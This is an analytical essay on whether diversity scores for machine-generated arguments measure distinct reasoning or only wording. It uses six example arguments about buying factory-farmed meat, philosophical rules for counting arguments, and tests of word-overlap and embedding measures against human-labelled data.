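# Do diversity scores for generated arguments count new reasoning or new wording?

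## What a diversity score is asked to show about generated arguments

A diversity score is a number computed from a set of texts and interpreted as a measure of how varied they are. Researchers who build text-generating systems use these scores because a good dialogue or story system should give many different answers to the same prompt instead of repeating one safe answer. The scores now matter for arguments too, because a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can easily write a thousand arguments on one moral question. Few people will read all thousand to find out how many different reasons they contain, so it is tempting to rely on a single number instead.

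Two recent experiments used generated arguments, one to train a model and the other to test models. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model on its own moral arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and paired each with five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. For each of the resulting 780 prompts, the model wrote eight competing arguments and judged them against one another, and its verdicts served as the training reward. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether models would drop an earlier judgement after being shown short persuasive arguments for different positions on moral dilemmas, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The instructions to GPT-4o required the arguments to be persuasive, concise, self-contained and suited to a given point on the answer scale, but did not require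 them to differ in their reasons.

Suppose someone runs a test like this with a thousand generated texts and reports a high diversity score. If the texts contain only thirty arguments, with about 33 versions of each on average, the test gives the model only thirty different reasons to change its position, far fewer than its size suggests. The failure rate also becomes hard to interpret. A model that gives way to exactly one of the thirty arguments will fail on about 3% of the texts if every argument has the same number of versions, but on 97% if 971 texts repeat that argument and the other 29 arguments appear once each. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, borrow two terms from ecology that describe this difference. Richness is the number of kinds in a collection, and evenness is how balanced their shares are. Both versions of the test have a richness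 of thirty, but only the first is even. Repetition is a realistic concern, since Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, found that 65.3% of human writers' main arguments were unique within a newspaper debate, compared with 3.4% of language models'.

### Six arguments about buying meat

An argument in the philosopher's sense is not a quarrel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines it as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. Here is a simple one, labelled A1:

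> Factory farming makes animals suffer severely. Paying for severe suffering is wrong without a good reason, and taste is not a good reason. So buying factory-farmed meat is wrong.

The first two sentences give the premises and the last one gives the conclusion. The general form of the step between them is called the inference pattern. A1 applies a general moral rule to a particular practice, and the same pattern would work with very different material. A1 includes the premise that taste is not a good reason but omits the premise that buyers have no other reason, so the reader has to supply the second one.

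Five variations on A1 each make one main change.

| Label | Text | Main change from A1 |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | Industrial sheds keep livestock in agony. Nobody should fund agony unless something adequate justifies it, and a pleasant flavour does not. Consumers therefore ought not to purchase flesh from such sheds. | Wording |
| A3 | A broiler chicken on a factory farm can barely stand under its own weight. Paying for severe suffering is wrong without a good reason, and taste is not a good reason. So buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. | Illustration |
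| A4 | Factory farming breeds drug-resistant bacteria that kill people. Paying for a deadly risk to people is wrong without a good reason, and taste is not a good reason. So buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. | Facts |
| A5 | Factory farming makes animals suffer severely. Paying someone to treat dogs that way would be wrong, and no relevant difference separates pigs from dogs. So buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. | Inference pattern |
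| A6 | Factory farming makes animals suffer severely, but one shopper's purchase does not change how many animals are raised. Buying what makes no difference is not wrong. So buying factory-farmed meat is not wrong. | Conclusion |

A2 paraphrases A1. It changes the wording but keeps the premises, the inference pattern and the conclusion. The only words the two share are "a", "and" and "not".

A3 replaces a general statement about suffering with the example of one chicken. The example is realistic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism* describes chickens whose bodies grow heavier than their bones can support. Whether A3 is a new argument is debatable. Taken literally, its premise is about only one bird, so it gives much weaker support to a conclusion about all factory-farmed meat. The more natural reading is that the bird illustrates A1's general statement. On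 that reading, A3 differs from A1 only in framing, meaning the example, tone or emphasis used to present an argument.

A4 uses the old pattern with new facts, and those facts would matter in a debate. Some philosophers, including Peter Carruthers, deny that animals have moral status and conclude that hurting them is not wrong in itself. Someone who holds that view can dismiss A1 but still has to answer A4, because the victims in A4 are people.

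A5 starts from the same fact as A1 but argues by analogy, reasoning from one case to another that resembles it in the relevant way. *Argument and Argumentation* gives a similar argument, that it is wrong for humans to farm animals because it would be wrong for aliens to farm humans for food. Disputes over analogies are usually about whether the two cases are similar enough. If an opponent found a morally important difference between pigs and dogs, A5 would fail but A1 would be unaffected.

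A6 has the same premise about suffering but the opposite conclusion. Several philosophers defend its factual premise by arguing that the food system is too large for one purchase to change, but others dispute it. *Moral Vegetarianism* illustrates a problem with A6's moral premise using an imaginary restaurant where the chef is a captive and the owner will run the place the same way however many customers come. Eating there may well be wrong even though it makes no difference. A model exposed only to A1, A2 and A3 would have had no training on these issues.

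The working count for the six texts is four distinct arguments, with A1, A2 and A3 counted as one and A4, A5 and A6 as one each. This fits ordinary practice in philosophy teaching. The handout *Argument Analysis* gives the example of someone who defends eating meat as part of the order of nature and also as part of a healthy diet, and it counts two reasons and therefore two arguments. Other rules give different totals for the six texts: comparing conclusions alone gives two arguments, and treating the chicken in A3 as a new premise gives five. *Moral Vegetarianism* fits much of the case against meat production into a single schema: some act is wrong, some way of producing meat involves that act, so that way of producing meat is wrong. The entry lists seven candidates for the act and three for the way of producing meat, so the schema could count as one argument or as many as 21. Any count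 depends on a rule for when two arguments are the same, and whoever reports the count has to defend that rule.

### Kinds of variety

Sets of arguments can vary in wording, topic, framing and reasoning, and one can change without the others. Topic is the easiest to mistake for reasoning. A4 changes the topic from animal pain to public health and makes a new argument. A5 also makes a new argument but stays on A1's topic. Adding a paragraph on the history of poultry farming before A1 would change what the text is about without adding a reason for the conclusion. A score that tracked topic would rise for A4 and the history paragraph but hardly change for A5.

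Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, drew a coarser distinction between content (what to say) and form (how to say it). In one of their examples, five replies to a question about what someone missed in the first 20 minutes all mean "not much" in different words. They also noted that writers can easily vary form while keeping content fixed, but can hardly vary content without changing form. A set of arguments with more lines of reasoning will therefore usually have more varied wording too, so a score that measures only wording can look like a measure of reasoning until someone tests it on paraphrases.

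Framing may be worth measuring in its own right. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and altered the texts while keeping the moral conflict the same. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after small wording edits but flipped when the point of view changed. A tester who cares about such effects has good reason to collect many framings. The resulting collection is accurately described as varied in framing, because presenting thirty arguments in a thousand framings doesn't add new arguments.

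People also confuse how varied a set of arguments is with whether it contains anything nobody has said before. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *One Model, Many Modes*. They define diversity as the expected difference between two responses a model gives to the same prompt, and novelty as the distance from a response to the nearest member of a reference set. A model can score well on diversity by giving a range of familiar responses. In their experiments, ordinary sampling averaged 1.92 for diversity and the minimum of 1.00 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 5.

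A1, A4 and A5 make a varied set, but none of them is new. A5, for example, is close to an argument that *Moral Vegetarianism* credits to Peter Singer, on which no difference between humans and animals would justify making animals suffer for food. Conversely, a thousand paraphrases of an argument that nobody had made before would be novel but almost entirely uniform. Novelty also depends on the choice of reference. Chen and colleagues take their reference responses from a base model, so their novelty score measures departure from that model's habits, and an argument could score high and still be common in philosophy journals. Nguyen and Ploeger point out that similarities between the items in a dataset do not indicate what is missing from it, so a within-set score for A1 to A5 could not show that A6 was absent.

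### Requirements on a valid score

Most diversity scores in use belong to four families. Word-overlap scores such as self-BLEU measure how many word sequences each text shares with the rest of its set, and less sharing means more diversity. Embedding scores represent each text as an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that related texts lie close together, and measure how far apart the texts lie. The Vendi score turns the similarities between all pairs of texts into an effective number of different texts. Cluster counts group texts that a person or program has judged alike and calculate diversity from the groups. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), for instance, uses GPT-4o to judge whether two responses follow different reasoning paths.

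The choice of embedding model alone can change a diversity score a good deal. For samples of 25 of their literary dilemmas, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues report Vendi scores of 3.27, 4.39 and 6.97 from three embedding models, and they warn readers to compare scores only within one model. These scores also measure the diversity of the dilemmas, not of the arguments the trained model wrote about them.

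A valid score for arguments must stay the same when A2, a paraphrase of A1, replaces A1 or is added to a set that already contains it. The score must rise when someone adds a distinct argument, such as A5 to a set of A1 and A4.

Both requirements have precedents. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) proposes three axioms for diversity measures in general. Under one, a set with a duplicate must score lower than the same set with a new item in the duplicate's place. The other two require the score to rise as items move apart and to change without sudden jumps. None of the fourteen existing measures the paper examines satisfies all three. These axioms apply to sets of a fixed size. For sets that grow, the paper cites a rule from Xie and colleagues that two sets combined must score higher than either alone. If the items were texts, adding A2 to A1 would raise the score under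 this rule, so the items here have to be arguments.

A score can fail when it compares pairs of texts or when it combines those comparisons into one number. Suppose a perfect judge assigns distance 0 to two texts with the same argument and distance 1 to any other pair, and the score is the average distance over all pairs. A1 and A4 score 1. Adding A2, a paraphrase, lowers the average to two thirds because one of the three pairs has distance 0. Adding A5, a new argument, instead leaves the average at 1 because every pair still has distance 1. The average breaks both requirements even though the judge made no mistakes. Using the same judgements to count groups of texts that share an argument correctly gives 2 for A1 and A4, 2 when A2 is added, and 3 when A5 is added instead.

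Few people check scores against requirements like these. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, complain that many datasets are described as diverse without a definition of the word, and Nguyen and Ploeger add that researchers rarely evaluate the measures themselves. A check may only compare a score with other automatic scores. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) calls its word-overlap and equation scores reliable proxies for reasoning diversity because they agreed with embedding-based and model-based scores across 1,560 generated responses. This agreement is weak evidence because wording and reasoning usually vary together, so a score that tracks wording will agree with one that tracks reasoning on most ordinary sets. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) compared conventional scores with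 human labels and concluded that the scores miss changes of approach in mathematical solutions.

A better check is to score sets that are already known to differ. Under the working count, A1, A2 and A3 together contain one argument, while A1, A4 and A5 contain three. Both sets have three texts on the same question with the same conclusion. If a score is higher for the first set than for the second, it is measuring something other than reasoning.

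## When two texts give the same argument

The working count of four for A1 to A6 depends on a rule for telling arguments apart, and the few philosophers who have discussed the rule disagree about it. Wreen (1998), in *A Few Remarks on the Individuation of Arguments*, searched quickly for earlier work and found almost none. Two of the paper's three rules therefore come from logic textbooks that mention the matter only in passing.

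### Conclusions, structures or inferences

In his textbook, Irving Copi counts arguments by their conclusions. One example is a newspaper passage that gives two independent reasons for building a national high-speed railway: airlines cannot keep up, and maintaining busy highways is getting more expensive. Copi counts the passage as one argument because both reasons support the same conclusion.

Monroe Beardsley never states a rule for counting arguments, but Wreen infers one from the way Beardsley writes about "the argument" of a passage in his textbooks. Under this rule, statements connected by steps of reasoning all belong to one argument, however many conclusions they include. If a text reasons from one statement to a second and from the second to a third, Copi would count two arguments and Beardsley would count one.

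Wreen considers both rules too coarse and counts each inference, meaning each step from premises to a conclusion, as one argument. The inference is the natural thing to count because a statement becomes a premise or a conclusion only when an inference connects it to something else.

Wreen's first objection to the coarser rules uses two proofs of God's existence. Anselm argued from the idea of God as the greatest conceivable being. Aquinas, in his Third Way, argued from things that might not have existed to something that must exist. Copi and Beardsley would have to count these as one argument because they share a conclusion, but Aquinas set out five proofs of that conclusion within two pages and clearly thought of them as separate arguments.

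The other objection concerns how to assess the combined argument. Suppose that Anselm's proof fails and the Third Way succeeds. If the two form one argument, calling it either good or bad overlooks one of these results. Calling it middling is also wrong, because the Third Way gives the reader sufficient reason to accept the conclusion.

This second objection is stronger because the first relies on an intuition that Copi may not have shared. It also applies to A1 and A4, since a reader can reject A1 and accept A4, and a single grade for both would hide that. A defender of Copi could reply that a case is as good as its best part. That would settle whether the conclusion stands, but it would not tell a tester which reasons worked.

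Applied to the six texts, the three rules give different totals.

| Rule | How it sorts the texts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Copi: count conclusions | A1 to A5 together, A6 apart | 2 |
| Beardsley: count connected structures | A1 to A5 together, A6 apart or joined to them | 1 or 2 |
| Wreen: count inferences | A1 and A2 together, A4, A5 and A6 apart, A3 with A1 or apart | 4 or 5 |

Beardsley diagrammed single passages, so applying his rule to a set means drawing all six texts in one diagram. A1 to A5 connect at their shared conclusion. A6 opens with the same statement about suffering as A1 and A5, and Beardsley allows one reason to support two conclusions, so that statement could connect A6 to the rest. However, the next word in A6 is "but", which suggests that the statement is a concession and not a reason, so two is the more natural total. Wreen's rule counts particular steps, so A1 and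 A4 count separately because their steps start from different facts. His total depends on whether the chicken in A3 is an illustration or a premise.

Wreen doesn't think Copi and Beardsley made a serious mistake. Both were writing for beginners, and people often speak loosely without harm. Someone might say that "the argument" is that John will miss his mortgage payments, because he has borrowed too much and his business has had setbacks. Strictly, there are two arguments, but nobody is misled. Loose counting is fine in conversation, where no one relies on the number of arguments, but not in a diversity score, which is only a count of them.

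### Acts and abstract objects

Comparing A1 with A2 assumes that two texts can contain the same argument, which some theories rule out. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, for example, define an argument as a group of speech acts (things a person does by uttering words) that together attempt to justify an opinion to a listener. If an argument is a particular act, A1 and A2 are two arguments because someone produced them on two occasions. A thousand generated texts would then contain a thousand arguments, even if every text were identical. They might also contain no arguments at all, because a computer producing sentences of the form "A, B so C" may express reasons without any act of arguing taking place, as Goddu (2014) suggests in *Towards A Foundation For Argumentation Theory*.

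Goddu's case against the view that arguments are acts starts from the fact that people treat arguments as repeatable. Teachers expect students to reproduce Anselm's argument, not a muddled version of their own. Acts do not repeat, because a person who raises a hand twice performs two acts of the same type. Written words do not repeat either, because two occurrences of "the" on a page consist of different ink. So whatever recurs when two students give Anselm's argument must be abstract.

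In *Arguments as Abstract Objects*, Simard Smith and Moldovan (2011) reach the same view from ordinary language. The sentence "Many arguments were given against adopting the proposal" is false if speakers only repeated one consideration. People therefore count arguments by their content, not by the number of speeches. Simard Smith and Moldovan compare arguments to chess, which people invented at some point in history and can now play in many places at once.

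In *The Concept of an Argument*, Hitchcock treats premises as types of act, so different people can use the same argument. This rule can also distinguish arguments that a comparison of content alone would count as the same. Hitchcock contrasts "Suppose that there is life on other planets" with "There is life on other planets", each followed by the conclusion that it makes sense to look for it. The two arguments have different premises because one speaker supposes what the other asserts. By the same reasoning, a version of A1 that began "Suppose factory farming makes animals suffer severely" would be a new argument.

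Goddu suspects that types of act depend on content anyway. Giving Anselm's argument in English in a high falsetto and giving it in booming Danish would count as the same type of act only because the content is the same. This disagreement matters less for counting than what the two views share. A type is itself abstract, so on either view two texts can share an argument only if arguments are abstract, and anyone who reports fewer arguments than texts is assuming that they are.

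Even if arguments are abstract, we still need a test for when two texts express the same one. Simard Smith and Moldovan require the same propositions (the contents that sentences express) and the same intended kind of support between them. In a clear example they take from Mark Vorobej, the conclusion that 25 is not a prime number can be drawn from "5 is a square root of 25" or from "25 is the square of 5", and the two texts can express the same argument.

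They also describe a case where the propositions match and the arguments still differ. Someone draws five red balls and one white ball from a bag and concludes that the bag holds more red balls than white. One person may be generalising from a sample, while another may be inferring the best explanation of the draws. On their conditions these are two arguments, though the text doesn't show the difference. Goddu (2024), in *Arguments as Propositions that are a Kind of Act?*, gives an example of identical wording that expresses different arguments in different dialects: "He just about scored a goal, so we can still win." In Britain "just about" usually means that he barely scored, and in the United States that he nearly did.

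A strict requirement of identical propositions would make even A1 and A2 different arguments, because agony is arguably worse than severe suffering and some factory farms keep animals in outdoor lots, not sheds. Cacean notes in *Content Analysis of Argumentation Structures*, a dissertation defended in 2024, that people seldom repeat a point in the same sentence, so a reader has to judge whether two different sentences were meant to say the same thing. Counting A1 and A2 as the same argument means ignoring small differences in meaning that do not affect the reasoning.

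### Hard cases

Deciding which differences to ignore is harder when a text leaves something out. A1 argues that buying meat is wrong because of the harm done on factory farms, but it doesn't state what connects the shopper to that harm. The connection could be that the purchase causes more animals to suffer, or that it rewards people for cruelty, which could be wrong even if it changed nothing. A6's factual premise, that one purchase does not change how many animals are raised, would refute the first version but not the second, which is a good reason to call the two versions different arguments.

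Logic does not determine which reading is correct. Analysts often add premises until the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but Cacean points out that many different additions can achieve this. It also helps to be faithful to what the writer meant and to avoid adding obviously false claims, though several readings may still remain. Goddu's 2014 paper raises the possibility that only texts, not arguments, can have missing premises. A1 would then be an incomplete text that could express either of two complete arguments.

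But the writer of A1 committed to neither version. A reader who reads one version into A1 and the other into A2 will find a difference that neither text contains. It seems safer to compare what the texts state, and to treat them as different arguments because of an unstated premise only when something in one of them shows which premise it needs.

A3 raises a different problem because it replaces a general premise with a single instance. An opponent could answer A3 by showing that the bird was unusually unhealthy, but that reply would not weaken A1, which is a reason to count A3 separately. The reason to count them as the same argument is that the bird reads more naturally as an illustration of the general premise.

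Cacean discusses a text whose example has a clearer role. The text claims that affirmative action can damage a country's development and then cites South Africa. One case is enough to show that something can happen, so the example supports the claim. A3 never states the general claim that its example would support or illustrate, so the reader has to supply it. Cacean also reports a finding by Merel Scholman and Vera Demberg that people labelling texts often disagree about whether an example explains a point or justifies it. We should therefore expect disagreement about A3, and anyone who includes such texts in a count should state which reading they use.

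Some texts differ only in how many steps they spell out. A1, for example, could be rewritten in three steps. First, factory farming makes animals suffer severely, so buying its meat pays for severe suffering. Second, taste is not a good reason and buyers have no other, so they have no good reason. Third, paying for severe suffering without a good reason is wrong, so buying the meat is wrong. Under a literal reading of Wreen's rule, this version contains three arguments and the original contains one, so a model could triple its count by spelling out its steps. The table's totals of four and five also depend on treating each text as a single inference, although A5 arguably makes two, from dogs to pigs and from pigs to buying meat.

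Wreen accepts that strict counting can be pedantic, since it would split a long logical proof into twenty or thirty arguments. Hitchcock has a better rule for this case, which treats a chain of steps as one complex argument but does not combine several arguments for the same conclusion. Logicians ask a more exact version of the question when they ask whether two formal proofs are the same.

Wreen would object that a chain can contain a strong step and a weak one, and so cannot receive a single grade. The objection is weaker here than it was against combining Anselm with Aquinas. If one necessary step fails, the chain no longer supports its final conclusion, so it is fair to call the whole chain bad. Independent reasons are different because one can succeed when the other fails. To find where a text goes wrong, a reader still has to examine each step, and for that task three may be the right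 count.

Applying Hitchcock's rule requires recognising independent reasons. Logicians distinguish linked premises, which work together, from convergent premises, which support the conclusion separately. *Argument Structure and Disciplinary Perspective* (Freeman, 1998) describes the usual test, which is whether removing a premise leaves a gap in the argument. A1's premises are linked because the fact that animals suffer doesn't support a conclusion about shoppers without the rule about paying for suffering.

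Many texts are less clear. Cacean takes a passage against the death penalty from later work by Freeman. The passage makes four points: there is no evidence that executions deter murder, they cannot bring back the victim, mistakes cannot be corrected, and the practice signals that brutality is an option for the state. Freeman counts one argument because the passage states its conclusion once and marks it with a single "hence". Cacean replies that a writer could number the four points without changing the meaning, and the passage would then seem to contain four arguments.

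It can also be unclear whether an argument gives one reason or two. One of Cacean's examples is an argument against a gene-editing therapy on the grounds that it can have off-target and epigenetic effects. These could count as two reasons because the effects can occur independently, or as one because both matter only as medical risks.

Freeman's way of counting would give one argument for a paragraph that joined the facts of A1 and A4 before a single "so", but two if the same facts were in separate paragraphs. A set's total should not depend on where the model put its paragraph breaks, which favours counting reasons separately when either could support the conclusion alone. If the writer holds that the two harms are enough only together, dividing the text would misrepresent it.

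The last hard case is a text that repeats A1's premises but draws a slightly stronger conclusion, that buying factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong. Someone collecting reasons would want to call it the same argument because it gives no new reason. But it claims more, and premises that support the weaker conclusion may not support the stronger one. The two texts are different arguments under Simard Smith and Moldovan's conditions because their final propositions differ. They are also different under Copi's rule, even though that rule counts A1 and A5 as the same argument.

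Ignoring small differences also makes arguments hard to count. Suppose the conclusion gets slightly stronger with each text in a series, from "wrong" to "seriously wrong" and eventually to "so wrong that the state should imprison buyers". A reader might judge each text to be the same argument as the one before it. If sameness carried over from pair to pair, the first and last texts would also be the same argument, and they are not. Judging which texts are "close enough" therefore doesn't sort them into groups that can be counted. Someone has to decide where one argument ends and the next begins, and the exact place will be partly arbitrary.

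### Whether the purpose decides

Each of these cases can be argued either way, so sameness may depend on what the count is for. Wreen's tolerance of loose talk and the variety of rules in use both suggest this. Grossi and Gabbay's *When Are Two Arguments the Same?* develops a theory of when arguments are equivalent, in a field that represents them as points in a network of attacks, without premises or conclusions. Because the points have no content, arguments about unrelated subjects could count as equivalent. That may be useful to someone studying the structure of conflicts, but it is useless to someone collecting reasons.

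The obvious objection is that this would let people defend any score. A developer whose thousand texts all paraphrased A1 could say the purpose was to count wordings and report a score of a thousand.

Whether two texts give the same argument depends partly on the purpose of counting. If the aim is to find out how many different reasons a model has to answer, a suitable rule groups two texts when every objection that defeats one also defeats the other. This separates A1 from A4 and A5, since the objection about moral status defeats A1 but not A4, and the objection to the dog analogy defeats only A5. A1 and A2 stay together unless we count the objection that not all factory farms use sheds. People still have to judge which objections are serious, but they can argue more productively about a particular objection than about sameness in general.

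The developer's defence also fails because Copi's, Beardsley's and Wreen's rules all count A1 and A2 as the same argument, though they disagree about A3, A4 and A5. Testing whether a model copes with many phrasings is a good reason to count wordings, but it would be a mistake to call the result a count of arguments. The purpose of a count can therefore justify any total from one to five for the six texts, but not six.

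Careful readers may reach different totals even when they all use the same rule. Cacean argues that this need not lead to "anything goes", and proposes having many trained readers analyse the same text and treating their results as a distribution. If seven readers out of ten counted four arguments in A1 to A6 and three counted five, the most common total would be four, the average would be 4.3, and a claim of twelve would have no support. The method takes a lot of work, because two readers are usually too few and the spread of readings can change from text to text. It also measures disagreement under one set of instructions, so it does not help in choosing the instructions.

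That choice can decide which of two models looks more diverse. Suppose one model produces A1, A4 and A5, and another produces A1, A2 and A6. If we count conclusions, the first model has one argument and the second has two. If we count inferences, the first has three and the second still has two. A researcher who picks the rule after seeing the texts can therefore decide which model scores higher, and could defend either rule by naming a respectable purpose. So the objection still partly holds unless researchers commit to a purpose and a rule before scoring.

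## Word overlap and embedding distance

The simplest diversity scores count repeated words without regard to meaning. They use n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words. For example, "taste is not" contains two 2-grams, "taste is" and "is not". Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams.

> distinct-n = number of different n-grams in the set ÷ total number of n-grams in the set

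A set that never repeats an n-gram scores 1, and heavy repetition brings the score close to 0.

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score that compares a machine translation with human translations. BLEU starts with the share of a text's n-grams that also appear in one or more reference texts. It is usually calculated by finding this share for n from 1 to 4, taking the geometric mean, and lowering the result if the text is shorter than its reference. Self-BLEU scores each text in a set using the other texts as references, then averages the scores.

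> BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼, where pₙ is the share of the text's n-grams that appear in the references
>
> self-BLEU = average BLEU of the texts in the set, each scored against the others

Identical texts give a self-BLEU of 1, so a lower value means more diversity. Some researchers compare the texts two at a time or leave out the 4-grams, so a self-BLEU score is hard to interpret without its settings.

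### A paraphrase that looks new

Word pairs (2-grams) are enough to test both scores on the six arguments by hand. The count below ignores capitals and punctuation, treats a hyphenated word as one word, and does not pair words across a full stop. Counted this way, A1 has 26 word pairs.

| Text | Relation to A1 under the working count | Word pairs shared with A1 |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | Same argument | 0 |
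| A3 | Same argument | 21 |
| A4 | Different argument | 19 |
| A5 | Different argument | 10 |
| A6 | Different argument, opposite conclusion | 10 |

The paraphrase, A2, has no word pairs in common with A1. Its BLEU score against A1 is 0, unless the program adjusts for zeros, because one zero share makes the product zero. A4 gives a new reason but shares 73% of A1's word pairs. Most of the overlap comes from the shared last sentence and one long run of words, "is wrong without a good reason, and taste is not a good reason". By these scores, the paraphrase differs more from A1 than A4 does, even though A4 gives a new reason.

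Distinct-2 has the same problem when a text is added to a set. A1 and A4 have 57 word pairs, 35 of them different, which gives a score of 0.61. Adding the paraphrase A2 raises the score to 0.74 (63 of 85), while adding the new argument A5 instead raises it to only 0.62 (52 of 84). A valid score would stay the same when A2 is added and rise when A5 is added.

Both scores also wrongly rank a set with one argument as more diverse than a set with three. Distinct-2 is 0.73 for the one-argument set (A1, A2 and A3) and 0.62 for the three-argument set (A1, A4 and A5). For self-BLEU, where more overlap means less diversity, an average of 48% of a text's word pairs recur elsewhere in the one-argument set, compared with 62% in the three-argument set.

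A2 keeps fewer of the original's words than most paraphrases do. The count shows that word-overlap scores can rank sets in the wrong order, but not how often this happens with real generated texts. The risk is greatest when a model fits many different reasons into the same template, as in A1 and A4.

### How embeddings place texts

Embedding scores try to get past wording by comparing meanings. One can picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The diversity score is the average distance over all pairs of texts:

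> cosine similarity of u and v = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) ÷ (length of u × length of v)
>
> mean pairwise distance = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs in the set

This is one case of a general method that Tevet and Berant describe, which is to average any measure of similarity between two sentences over all pairs and reverse the sign. The example of the perfect judge showed that averaging alone can make a score fail both requirements for validity.

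Researchers use embedding similarity to measure repetition in generated arguments. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), a language model splits each turn of a debate into one to four arguments. Each argument's score is its highest embedding similarity to any argument from an earlier turn, and the average of these scores measures how much the turn repeats. If A5 appeared in a later turn than A1, it could score high because the two share a subject and conclusion, even though A5 reasons differently.

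Whether that happens depends on how developers trained the embedding model. The standard method is contrastive training, which moves the embedding of a query closer to that of a matching text and further from those of a batch of non-matching texts. The resulting distances reflect whatever counted as a match. For a search engine, articles defending and attacking factory farming both match a question about it. If the other texts in the batch come from unrelated questions, the model can identify the matching text by subject alone, so training does little to make the embeddings reflect stance or inference pattern.

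Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, measured how far topic outweighs stance in three embedding models. Each query combined a claim with an instruction, such as to find arguments supporting it. A program retrieved the arguments whose embeddings were closest to the query's. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest of the three models, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments in one test were about the right claim but on the wrong side. If supporting and attacking arguments were equally common, a model that found the right claim and picked the side at random would pick the wrong side about 50% of the time.

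Sparacino and colleagues also deleted the query's words one at a time. The words of the claim accounted for about 75% of the total change in similarity, and removing a stance word such as "supporting" made little difference on average. Further training on pairs of opposed arguments cut the stance errors to 2%. But it also raised the rate at which the model retrieved arguments about the wrong claim, from 5.6% to 12.9% on another test set. More varied training examples reduced this side effect in the stronger models. Embeddings can therefore represent stance if developers train them to. The error rates do not apply directly to diversity scores, which compare arguments with one another and involve no instruction.

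Differences in vocabulary can also make an embedding or a word count look better than it is. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (2020) reports that opinions for and against a proposal have high text similarity in many collections. But in a collection about trade unions, 60% of the claims on one side used the phrase "collective bargaining" and none on the other side did. Simple word-based measures did relatively well on collections like this. Someone who tested a score only on the trade-union data might conclude that it detects disagreement, even if it only detects that phrase.

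An embedding has to represent an argument's topic, stance, tone, vocabulary and reasoning together in a single list of numbers. It might place A2 close to A1 because the two have the same subject and meaning, which would be an improvement on word overlap. It is harder to place A5 farther from A1 than A2 is, because A5 repeats two of A1's three sentences word for word.

### Arguments that people have labelled

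Two collections of argument pairs with human labels allow a more direct test. In *Measuring the Similarity of Sentential Arguments in Dialog*, Misra, Ecker and Walker (2017) used 6,000 pairs of sentences from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Three workers rated each pair from 0 (different topics) to 5 (completely equivalent). They looked for shared facets, which are specific points that recur in a debate, such as the claim in the gun debate that criminals will have guns even if the law forbids it.

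The workers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Predictions from the cosine similarity of a standard set of word embeddings correlated with the ratings at only 0.20 to 0.47, depending on the topic. Predictions from shared n-grams did about as well, at 0.24 to 0.46. In one pair, both sentences claimed that the death penalty costs more than life imprisonment. The workers' average rating was 4.33, but the prediction from n-grams was 2.43 and from word embeddings 2.90.

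*Classification and Clustering of Arguments with Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Reimers, Schiller and colleagues, 2019) tested several newer embeddings on the same pairs. Their correlations with the ratings were 0.25 to 0.35, below the 0.47 for tf-idf, a word-overlap measure that gives more weight to rarer words.

Reimers and colleagues also built their own collection of 3,595 pairs on 28 topics, where embeddings did slightly better than tf-idf. On F1, which is 1 for perfect labelling and falls with missed or false matches, embeddings scored 0.64 to 0.66, tf-idf 0.61, random guessing 0.48 and people 0.78. A language model they trained on labelled pairs from some of the topics scored 0.74 on the others. The similarity that general-purpose embeddings measured evidently differed somewhat from the kind the workers had in mind.

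These embeddings are long out of date. In *HUME* (2025), the best of 13 more recent models beat people on several ordinary similarity and clustering tasks, in one case by 84.6% to 49.2%. But strong performance on general benchmarks doesn't always carry over to specific tasks. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) compared 32 embedding models with the way people grouped statements, and the models that matched people best differed from those at the top of a standard benchmark in the same language.

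Full language models also judge argument similarity poorly without specific training. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the pairs from Reimers and colleagues, using all four original labels instead of just similar and dissimilar. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored an F1 of 0.44 with no extra training, and the best model trained on the task scored 0.64. These scores can't be compared with the 2019 ones because of the extra labels. Stronger language models have also appeared since.

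An embedding that matched the human labels perfectly could still fail to measure reasoning, because the labels mostly record which point a sentence is about. Reimers and colleagues give two sentences on net neutrality as an example of similar arguments. One is a goal of affordable internet access for everyone, and the other is a warning that without some measure only paying users will enjoy the full network. Both concern equal access, but a goal and a warning about consequences support a policy in different ways. A1 and A5 would probably also count as similar, because both are about animal suffering.

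*Sentence Similarity Based on Contexts* (2021) says the ratings from Misra and colleagues cover both the claim and the way of reasoning. Their rating scale only partly supports this. Two arguments on opposite sides of the same facet get a 3, which is higher than the score for arguments on different facets, even ones that support the same conclusion. *Using Summarization to Discover Argument Facets in Online Ideological Dialog* (2017) defends this choice by comparing arguments to antonyms. Just as two words can be opposites only if they belong to the same field of meaning, two arguments can contradict each other only if they concern the same facet.

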